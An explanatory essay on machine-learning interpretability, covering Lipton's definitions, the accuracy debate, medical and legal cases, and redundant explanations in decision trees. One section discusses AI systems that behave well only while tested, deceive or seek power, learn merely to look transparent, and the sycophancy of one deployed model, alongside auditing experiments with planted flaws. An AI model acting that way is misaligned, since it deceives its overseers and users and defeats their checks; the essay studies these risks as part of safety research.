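# Interpretability in machine learning: its cost in effectiveness, its value for robustness and public explanation, and whether decision trees are transparent

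## What counts as an interpretable model, and what is in dispute

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Lenders use models to score applicants, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of death, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Many people want to understand these models, for reasons such as trust and fairness, but they disagree about what that requires. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) reviewed the research of the time and found many papers that called their models interpretable without argument. He concluded that the word covers several separate ideas.

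Ten years later, the meaning of "interpretable" is not much more settled. According to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), most work in the field still defines interpretability informally. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods regarded as interpretable but does not try to measure how interpretable each one is, because there is no generally accepted measure.

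### Models, data and accuracy

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The entries in the description, such as a loan applicant's income or number of late payments, are called features. Nearly all of the dispute concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions come close to those outcomes. A lender, for example, would supply records of old loans and whether each borrower repaid.

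For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy is the share that are correct. A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside at random before training. Training accuracy is the model's accuracy on the training cases, and test accuracy is its accuracy on the cases set aside. When researchers write that one model predicts better than another, they usually mean that it has higher test accuracy.

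Test accuracy does not reveal when a model relies on peculiarities of its training data, because the test cases come from the same source and share them. Lipton gives an example in the later, published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: if the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier may end up labelling every orange object a basketball, and further photographs from that collection will not expose the mistake. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. Christoph Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists some that researchers have found in practice. Two that did not lower the test score were in a model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and one that detected whales from artefacts in the audio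 files.

Shortcuts cause harm under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, without being any more creditworthy. The chapter also describes a real startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate those two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use for real patients.

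### Five kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If one feature is the number of years at the current address, each extra year changes the score by the same amount for every applicant, and anyone can read that amount off the formula. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that only linear models behave this way everywhere. For yes-or-no outcomes, a variant called logistic regression turns the sum into a probability.

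An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f(x) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Now the first two years at an address might affect the prediction a lot, and the twentieth not at all. The effect of each feature still does not depend on the values of the others, so a person can plot and examine each curve separately. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of features.

A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions about the features. Each answer determines the next question, and the last one leads to a prediction. The standard algorithm tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats the search inside each of the two resulting groups. Afterwards it prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size. The end points are the leaves. Each leaf covers one region Rᵢ of the possible inputs and has one prediction cᵢ for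 every case in it, so a tree with m leaves also has a formula:

f(x) = c₁·1[x in R₁] + … + cₘ·1[x in Rₘ]

where each bracket equals 1 if the case falls in that region and 0 otherwise.

A tree ensemble combines many trees. Boosting trains them one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to make a prediction. A random forest averages the outputs of trees grown separately on random samples of the data. The individual questions are as simple as in a single tree, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that ensembles have a poorer reputation for interpretability.

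A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Language models are neural networks, often with billions of weights. The arithmetic is simple, but these models are hard to interpret because a single weight's effect depends on so many others that the weight seldom has an evident meaning of its own.

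### A lender's tree

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income, a guarantor or savings. A tree can express this rule by raising the three questions in that order:

```
Steady income?
├── yes → approve
└── no  → Guarantor?
          ├── yes → approve
          └── no  → Savings?
                    ├── yes → approve
                    └── no  → decline
```

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the tree rejects only one of them. An applicant with savings but no steady income and no guarantor is approved after all three questions. The path explanation for a prediction is the full list of answers that led to it, so hers includes all three, even though her savings would have been enough whatever the first two answers were.

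A linear model can express the same rule by giving one point for each of the three assets and approving applicants with at least one point. It makes the same predictions as the tree for all eight kinds of applicant, but it has no sequence of questions. So a person might want to understand the function from inputs to predictions, or the procedure that computes it. Räz concentrates on the function and calls understanding it functional interpretability. Most writers do not say which of the two they mean.

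### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton's division of interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation has become the usual starting point. Transparency comes from the model itself, because a person can follow its workings, while a post-hoc explanation is an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model may be transparent.

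A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters, work through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the output. The lender's tree easily meets this standard. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is limited enough that people could disagree by a few orders of magnitude at most. Trees complicate the idea because a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed for a single prediction. A full tree twenty questions deep has more than a million leaves, but each applicant answers only twenty questions. Someone could trace one applicant through it in a minute without learning how the tree treats the others.

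Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, despite their reputation. A deep tree, or a linear model with enough features, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore have to keep them small. Billa and colleagues, for example, capped the depth of their standard trees at six questions.

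In a decomposable model, every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words, as "Does the applicant have savings?" does. A model can be simulatable without being decomposable. *Interpretability in ML*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree that classifies images of handwritten digits by the brightness of single pixels. The tree is only three questions deep and gets half of the images right. Anyone can follow it by hand, but nobody can tell from looking at it why it checks those pixels. Trees that used meaningful features, such as the width of the image or the number of corners, got 33% right at the same depth and needed ten levels to reach about 50%. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) reserves the word "feature" for inputs that carry meaning, so he would not call a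 pixel a feature.

Conversely, a person can interpret a model's components without understanding the whole model, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note in a survey also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They add that this works only up to a point, and not for deep trees or linear models with hundreds of features.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons that researchers did not understand. Such a guarantee may matter a good deal to a lender who retrains a model every month, but probably not to an applicant, since a well-understood procedure can still produce a model that nobody can read. Billa and colleagues instead use "algorithmic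 transparency" to mean that the calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny. Their examples include the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar stored cases.

Post-hoc explanations come in many forms. A second model may write a justification in words. A saliency map marks the pixels that would change the output most if altered. Some methods fit a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case, and others point to similar past cases, as a doctor might cite earlier patients. These methods work on opaque models without reducing their accuracy. But the explanation may not match what the model computed, and a developer who tunes explanations until people like them may end up with plausible falsehoods. A loan officer who explains a refusal is also giving a post-hoc explanation, since humans, as Lipton remarks, have none of his three forms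 of transparency.

Others define these terms differently. Leblanc describes two schools, one that explains opaque models and one that rejects them in favour of readable ones, and he reserves "interpretability" for what a person can learn from the predictor alone. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "explainability" to mean connecting a model to what scientists already know about its subject. The claim that trees are "explainable" can therefore be true under one paper's definition and false under another's, without any disagreement about trees themselves.

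### The common view of 2013

Before Lipton wrote, there was already a fairly stable opinion about which models are readable. Luke Muehlhauser summarised it in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, where he was then executive director. He called it a common view rather than a consensus, because he found a consensus hard to identify.

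The view starts from the black box, a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow or are not allowed to see. Testing such a model from outside gives some confidence in it, and being able to inspect the inside as well gives people more ways to check that it is reliable. The most powerful methods, however, tend to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser quotes Nusser (2009), who writes that neural networks usually predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually limited in their predictions. Where a failure can kill someone, Nusser prefers models that domain experts can validate, since good test results cannot prove that a black box will perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Muehlhauser also quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, who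 expected that an auditor might discover why a decision tree had reached its judgments, but that this could prove nearly impossible with a complicated neural network.

Muehlhauser had reservations about all this. He thought a logical system with 200 rules might well be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he questioned whether that would hold with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the network for what it "believes" about any given variable, he observed, and the rule system may not allow that. He also wondered whether a label such as "logic-based" predicts transparency at all, and how much of a system's transparency comes from a good user interface. His worry about scale anticipates Lipton's point about deep trees. If both are right, a buyer or regulator can learn little about a model's transparency from the name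 of the method without knowing the model's size.

The common view also holds that readable models perform worse, but this is still disputed. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of how people design models.

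### The claims in dispute

The common view bundles together claims that could be true or false independently, and its critics and defenders have added more. Five of them matter most:

1. Decision trees, linear models and additive models are transparent, so a person who reads one knows how it reaches its predictions.
2. A model that people can read predicts less accurately than the best black box for the same task.
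3. Reading a model helps people make it more robust, so that its performance holds up better under distribution shift or when someone deliberately alters the inputs.
4. Transfer learning, which means training a model on a large, broad body of data and then adapting it to a narrower task, would give the same robustness with no explanation at all.
5. Institutions that use models to decide about people can answer to the public for those decisions only if the models are transparent.

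## What interpretability is supposed to be for

Whether a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy depends on why people want to understand it. Lipton reviewed the purposes researchers had given for interpretability and found that people ask for it when the score that training maximises differs from what they care about once the model is in use. For example, an employer who uses a model to rank applicants wants productive staff but also legal and ethical choices, and nobody knows how to write ethics into the formula that training optimises.

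Doshi-Velez and Kim made this idea more precise in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, where the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters and nobody can quantify the omission. This differs from uncertainty that can be quantified, as when engineers calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for it.

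Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where nothing important is missing. Ad servers, postal code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems all do without it, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied and validated the system so well that people trust it. Mid-air collisions are extremely serious, so on this account high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim also call explanation only one of the ways to make gaps visible. Each purpose therefore raises the questions of who has to understand what, and whether testing or better training could achieve the same end.

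### Trust and new conditions

Many papers recommend interpretability as a way to earn trust, but Lipton thinks "trust" could mean several things. If it means confidence that a model predicts accurately, good test results should be enough. If it means feeling comfortable with a model one understands, people may feel that way even when the model is no better. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control. That is reasonable if the model makes mistakes only on cases where people do too, which anyone can check by giving both the same cases, without looking inside the model.

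Testing helps less when conditions change. Lipton retells a case from Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues, whose model for predicting pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern.

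The person who needs to understand the model here is a doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma, and she only needs to see how the model uses that one feature. A tester who already suspected a problem could find it without reading the model, by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. So reading the model mostly helps to find mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

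A model can serve one of these purposes and fail another, as credit scores show. The American scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can learn that their debt ratio and late payments count, and FICO suggests guides to improving a score. But a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. She then looks like a safer risk without being one, like the loan applicants who switched to Oxford shoes. The model keeps borrowers informed, but it may fail a lender who needs predictions that stay accurate once borrowers respond to them. The model's readability probably makes this problem worse, since it is hard to game a score without knowing what goes into it.

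### Discovery and advice

Researchers also read models to learn about the world. A simple regression might show an association between thalidomide use and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. An unobserved cause could produce both, so Lipton hopes only for hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees a similar use in biology. He observes that models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequence data without giving biologists much insight into the patterns behind the predictions.

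The boldest version of this hope comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internals of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another writer's account of his thinking, describes what he calls microscope AI. Developers would train a network to predict but never let it act, and people would inspect it to find out what it had learned. Instead of using Google Translate, for example, they would have access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Testing can't replace this inspection, because it measures how well a network predicts, and the scientist wants to know what the network has learned about the subject. Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with systems that act.

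When a model advises a person who makes the final decision, the person may need more than the prediction. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper. If he only names a conference, she cannot combine his knowledge with her own. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary model that American judges consult on bail and parole. Its risk score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

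A list of inputs would tell judges which facts COMPAS considers, but knowing how far to adjust its score is harder. A judge who cannot see how COMPAS weighs related facts, such as earlier offences, may count the same thing twice.

### Errors and unfairness in high-stakes decisions

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting as the two main reasons to require a model that people can understand. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. By interpreting the models, her team was able to correct problems in the dataset and discovered that some assumptions about where the data came from were false.

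Her clearest example of an error is a humble one. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and people type them in. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or nearly three forms in four. (Rudin puts it more cautiously, at more than half.) Two defendants with identical histories could get different bail decisions because of a typing error. Rudin's alternative is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and the same calculation gives it a mistake on about 3% of forms. This argument favours short models more than transparent ones, since a secret formula with three inputs would suffer just as few typing errors. Transparency does let the defendant redo the calculation and find the mistake.

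Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation as a remedy. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Even when its outputs match, an explanation may rely on different features from the black box. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

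*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is less strict, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate as a team. This is compatible with Rudin's point about COMPAS, because an approximate explanation may help a doctor use a model and still be poor evidence for an accusation against the model.

What an auditor must understand also depends on the kind of unfairness she is looking for. To find out whether a model uses race, she needs its inputs and perhaps its formula. She can check whether it wrongly labels more people of one race as dangerous using only its past predictions and what happened afterwards. The person affected may instead want grounds to contest the decision. Lipton thinks this requires an explanation whose claims could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

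### Whether testing is enough

In December 2017 the machine learning conference NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, hosted a symposium called *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Its organisers argued that black boxes were unsuitable for self-driving cars, because engineers need ways to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes. The programme included a debate on whether interpretability is necessary, listed as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). Caruana and Simard argued that it is, against Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, and the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger.

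According to one viewer of the recording, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end. Drug developers test in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. People took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied, citing the pneumonia model, that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

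In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied to a speaker who had likened machine learning to alchemy. He observed that in the history of technology, inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He was defending how researchers develop methods, not the use of black boxes on patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warned that accurate models can be dangerous in hospitals because nobody yet understands them. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he gave another reason for wanting intelligible models, which is that people can edit them. A test can reveal that a model mishandles asthma, but correcting that without changing the rest requires knowing where in the model to look.

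The philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with drugs. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Because less accurate models put patients at risk, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit in return.

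London does not think the pneumonia case shows a need for interpretability, because the model correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who dies under standard care. Using it to decide who needs treatment is a mistake, and a hospital can avoid that mistake by restricting each model to its validated uses. This is a good answer if hospitals keep to the restriction. But someone must notice that predicting deaths and deciding on treatment are different uses, and in this case people noticed because they could see how the model used asthma in its predictions.

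Ordinary medical practice supports the comparison. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. The review concludes that the arguments so far do not make explainability necessary where a clinician stays involved in the decision, but that procedural fairness rules out black boxes that make decisions without human involvement.

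Maya Krishnan makes a more general objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020), denying that the black box problem is as important as people think, or even well defined. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. The auditor who compares error rates by race is using one such alternative. Researchers overlook these alternatives when they treat interpretability as the goal itself.

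Krishnan also doubts that an account of a model's workings would justify its output. When we ask a person why she gave an answer, a description of her neurons firing doesn't help. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between the reason that moves someone to act and the reason that makes the act right. A lender could show an applicant every step of the calculation behind her refusal and still have to justify those steps to her as a fair way to decide. But it is hard to judge whether a decision rested on good reasons without knowing what it rested on, so the causal account may be necessary even if it is never sufficient. Krishnan does not go as far as her title, *Against Interpretability*, suggests. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, quotes her as saying that she makes no "decisive case" for abandoning the concept.

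Some sceptics add that human decisions are not interpretable either. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same NIPS symposium, replies that nobody acts on this logic, since everyone asks other people to explain themselves. Any speaker at the conference, for example, could have explained why they submitted a paper and how that led to a trip to California. He is just as critical of his own side, where researchers keep repeating that doctors will not accept a black box, though hardly any have asked doctors what they would accept. Some demands could not be met by any method of interpretation, such as lenders insisting on a model that understands what a loan is.

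Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it well, and clinicians may ignore or misuse a system they do not understand. An imaginary case from *Stop comparing spells* (2026) illustrates this. Model A uses five familiar measurements to warn of cardiac arrest and catches 75% of cases. Model B combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully interpret, and catches 85%. Out of 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, A would identify 750 and B 850. If staff act on 90% of A's correct warnings but only 75% of B's, they will reach 675 patients with A and about 638 with B. Leaving false alarms aside, staff will reach more patients with B only if they act on its correct warnings more than about 88% as often as on A's.

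Those response rates are invented, and the real ones could favour either model. A hospital could measure them by trying both models on its wards and counting survivors, as in a drug trial. So the gap that Hatherley and colleagues point to is a strong objection to relying on accuracy in stored records, but a much weaker one to the position of London, who wants such trials before hospitals adopt a model. Clinicians' willingness to act on a model's advice also doesn't always help patients. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, clinicians may place unwarranted confidence in models promoted as explainable, and seem to become worse at catching the models' major errors.

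In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two camps. He argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or clinicians from making good decisions with it. A hospital with good trial results from its own wards would therefore have less reason to worry about opacity than one that adopts a model from elsewhere.

### Systems that might deceive their testers

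Amodei bases much of his case for interpretability on the possibility that advanced AI systems could behave well during testing because they are being tested. Training could produce a system that deceives people or seeks power, although nobody intended it. He writes that talking to the system is an unreliable way to find out, much like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants developers to be able to examine a model's internals, as a doctor uses an MRI scan, and to find faults before release, such as tendencies to lie and weaknesses that users could exploit.

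This requires far more of interpretability than the pneumonia case did. The doctor in that case had to see the effect of one feature, but a developer who wants to rule out deception has to know that deception is absent from the whole network. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million internal patterns corresponding to concepts in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

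Some early evidence suggested that the tools help. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify the flaw. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But they could also use other methods, so the result does not show that they needed the tools. Olah's group at OpenAI had earlier run a stricter version of this test. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

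Better training may not solve the problem. Olah considered rewarding models for how they reach an answer as well as for the answer itself, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work, but a model trained this way may learn only to look transparent.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, and perhaps the only one. By 2025 he had given up both beliefs. Existing tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a network's computations to check their findings against, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. A capable system might also learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read. Nanda considers behavioural tests just as fallible, and now treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

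A layer can be worth having even if it is no better than the others, provided it fails on different cases. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous behaviour. If their failures are independent, only 4% gets past both, but if they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. Nanda suggests using detectors of internal activity that take little compute to decide which cases need a more intensive examination. Testers might also alter a model's internal state so that it no longer detects that it is being tested, which would make the behavioural tests more informative.

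Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful about the field as a whole. Potts replies to those who think neural networks are too complex to understand that people designed and built them, so they should be easier to study than living things, whose complexity does not discourage biologists. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people design the training procedure, not the billions of weights it produces. Still, researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which biologists cannot do.

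He disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved any models, citing examples that go back to 2013. That year, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of attributing a network's outputs to parts of its input to develop a leading image classifier. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability work. That makes his position easier to defend, but a sceptic can doubt the value of looking inside networks and still accept informal analysis.

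Potts concedes most on safety, where he cannot yet point to a success for interpretability. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it through further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used analysis of the network's internals to foresee the problem or guide the repair. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

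## Why the path through a decision tree can be a poor explanation

Many of these purposes depend on knowing why the model made a particular prediction about a particular person. A decision tree seems to show this without extra work. Anyone can read off the tests that the person passed, and a path usually involves far fewer features than the dataset contains. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent the standard algorithm for growing trees, wrote that on interpretability "trees rate an A+".

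Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, quote and dispute that grade. They show that paths often contain tests with no bearing on the prediction. Lipton objected that trees can grow too large to follow, but this problem applies even to very small trees.

### Sufficient, minimal and smallest reasons

The objection relies on a standard from logic for what counts as a reason. Let f be the model, x the input and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if, for every possible input z,

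zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S  ⟹  f(z) = f(x)

A set S of features is sufficient if anyone who shares the applicant's values for those features gets the same prediction, whatever their other features are. S is a minimal sufficient reason if it is sufficient and no smaller set contained in it is. To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to remove each feature on its own and test whether the remaining features are still sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset of S were sufficient, some subset missing only one feature would be too.

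In the lender's tree from the first section, the applicant who has only savings goes through all three tests. Her savings alone are a minimal sufficient reason, because the only smaller set is the empty set, which would be sufficient only if the lender approved everybody. Her path explanation also includes "no steady income" and "no guarantor", which could only have hurt her.

A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has savings, and also anyone who has both a steady income and a guarantor. An applicant with all three has two minimal reasons, {savings} and {income, guarantor}. Neither contains a superfluous item, but only {savings} is the smallest possible. This distinction greatly affects how hard reasons are to compute.

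Sufficient reasons depend only on a model's predictions. The linear model that gives one point for each asset makes the same predictions as the first lender's tree, so it has the same minimal reasons. The path, however, depends on how the tree reaches its prediction, and it would change if the lender asked the questions in another order.

A path can also leave out a good reason. An applicant with both a steady income and savings is approved after the first question, so savings never appear in her path. In the later paper *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) set such cases aside and look only for reasons within the path, because these hold for everyone who reaches the same leaf. They call a path redundant if some of its tests can be removed and the rest still guarantee the prediction.

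### Why redundancy has no upper limit

Reordering the lender's questions would not help. If the question about savings came first, the applicant with only savings would get a one-item path, but the question about some other asset would come last, and an applicant with only that asset would get a long path.

Izza and colleagues prove that a path through a decision tree can be any number of times as long as the reason for the decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of m conditions. To decline an applicant who meets none, a tree has to check all m, since she might meet any condition it left out. An applicant who differs from her only in the last answer follows the same path up to that question, so her path also has m tests. But she meets one condition, which alone guarantees approval, so her path is m times as long as the reason. Even the smallest possible tree for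 this rule has such a path.

The theorem shows how redundant a path can be, but not how often paths are that redundant. Only one of the 2ᵐ possible combinations of answers follows the longest path to approval, or one in 1,024 when there are ten conditions. Milder redundancy is much more common. Everyone who fails the first test and is still approved has at least one unnecessary item on their path, and for large m these cases make up nearly half of all combinations.

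Some rules avoid the problem. If a lender approved applicants who met exactly one of two conditions, changing either answer would always change the outcome, so both tests would always be necessary. A tree has no redundancy only if every path is a minimal reason. Izza and colleagues show that only a narrow class of functions can be represented by such a tree, and they think trees trained on real data are very unlikely to fall into that class.

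### A tree for tic-tac-toe

One might hope that redundancy is a symptom of carelessly grown trees. Rudin and two colleagues developed an algorithm called OSDT that searches for the tree with the best possible balance between few errors and few leaves. They applied it to finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task is to predict whether X has won:

```
X in the centre?
├── yes → win
└── no  → X top left?
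          ├── yes → X bottom left?
          │         ├── yes → win
          │         └── no  → X top right?
          │                   ├── yes → win
          │                   └── no  → no win
          └── no  → X bottom right?
                    ├── yes → X bottom left?
                    │         ├── yes → win
                    │         └── no  → X top right?
                    │                   ├── yes → win
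                    │                   └── no  → no win
                    └── no  → no win
```

The tree has an accuracy of 83%. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) finds a minimal reason for each of its eight paths and shows that six of them contain redundant answers. The worst is the five-question path that ends in a win, where an X in both the bottom right and top right corners guarantees the prediction whatever is in the other three squares.

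The minimal reasons for "win" are an X in the centre or Xs in two neighbouring corners, and this one rule describes the whole tree. The diagram contains all the information needed to find the rule, but few people would see it at first glance, and no single path reveals it.

### Removing the unnecessary tests

A short procedure turns any path into a minimal reason:

1. Fix the features that the path tests, and let all the others take any value.
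2. Free one of the fixed features too.
3. Walk through the tree from the top. At a question about a free feature, follow every branch. At a question about a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature on the path has had its turn. The features still fixed are a minimal reason.

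If we leave the income question open for the applicant with only savings, we have to follow both branches at the top of the tree. One leads directly to approval, and the other leads there through her remaining answers, so the explanation doesn't need the income test. Leaving the guarantor question open as well adds only another approving leaf, so that test can also go. If we leave the savings question open too, we can reach the one leaf that declines, so savings must stay in the explanation.

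This takes polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. There is one walk for each feature on the path, and each walk visits a node at most once. With 1,000 nodes and 20 features, that is at most 20,000 visits, whereas trying every subset of the 20 features would take more than a million walks. One round is enough because a feature found necessary stays necessary. Later steps only free more features, which can add reachable leaves but never remove any.

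When a path has several minimal reasons, the procedure can find a different one depending on which feature it starts with, and it does not always find the smallest.

### How much redundancy real trees contain

In 2020 Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 80 public datasets. They used a commercial program from the company Interpretable AI, with trees limited to a depth of six questions, and ITI, a well-known older program, with pruning switched on. On average, 32% of the paths in the commercial program's trees and 47% of those in ITI's were redundant.

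Redundancy varied widely around these averages. On a dataset for rating cars, 86% of the commercial program's paths were redundant, while on a dataset of handwritten digits none were. For the "adult" census dataset, the commercial program's tree had 42 paths, a third of them redundant. ITI's tree for the same data was 17 questions deep and had 255 paths, three quarters of them redundant.

The excess on each redundant path was more modest. Across the 30 datasets that the paper tabulates, the average share of unnecessary features on the commercial program's redundant paths ranged from 17% to 45%, and for most datasets it was close to a quarter. On a path of six questions, a quarter is one or two unnecessary questions, which a reader could probably tolerate.

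In a deep tree, a path can contain many more tests than are needed to explain the prediction. The 2022 paper includes an ITI tree 48 tests deep, built for a thyroid dataset. One of its paths has 40 tests, but the minimal reasons within that path need only five or six features. This is partly because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path. Someone given all 40 tests as an explanation would still have to work out which features are needed.

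Izza and colleagues also examined 24 trees that textbooks and surveys had printed as illustrations, and every one had at least one redundant path. The first tree in the 1984 book by Breiman and three colleagues had two redundant paths out of four. Authors chose these trees because they were easy to follow, so size is not the only cause of the problem.

The papers report that redundant paths cover up to 98% of feature space, but this does not justify their conclusion that such trees cannot give a succinct explanation for the vast majority of cases. Feature space contains every possible combination of values, and real cases may be concentrated in a small part of it. A path that covers most combinations might therefore apply to few actual people, or the reverse.

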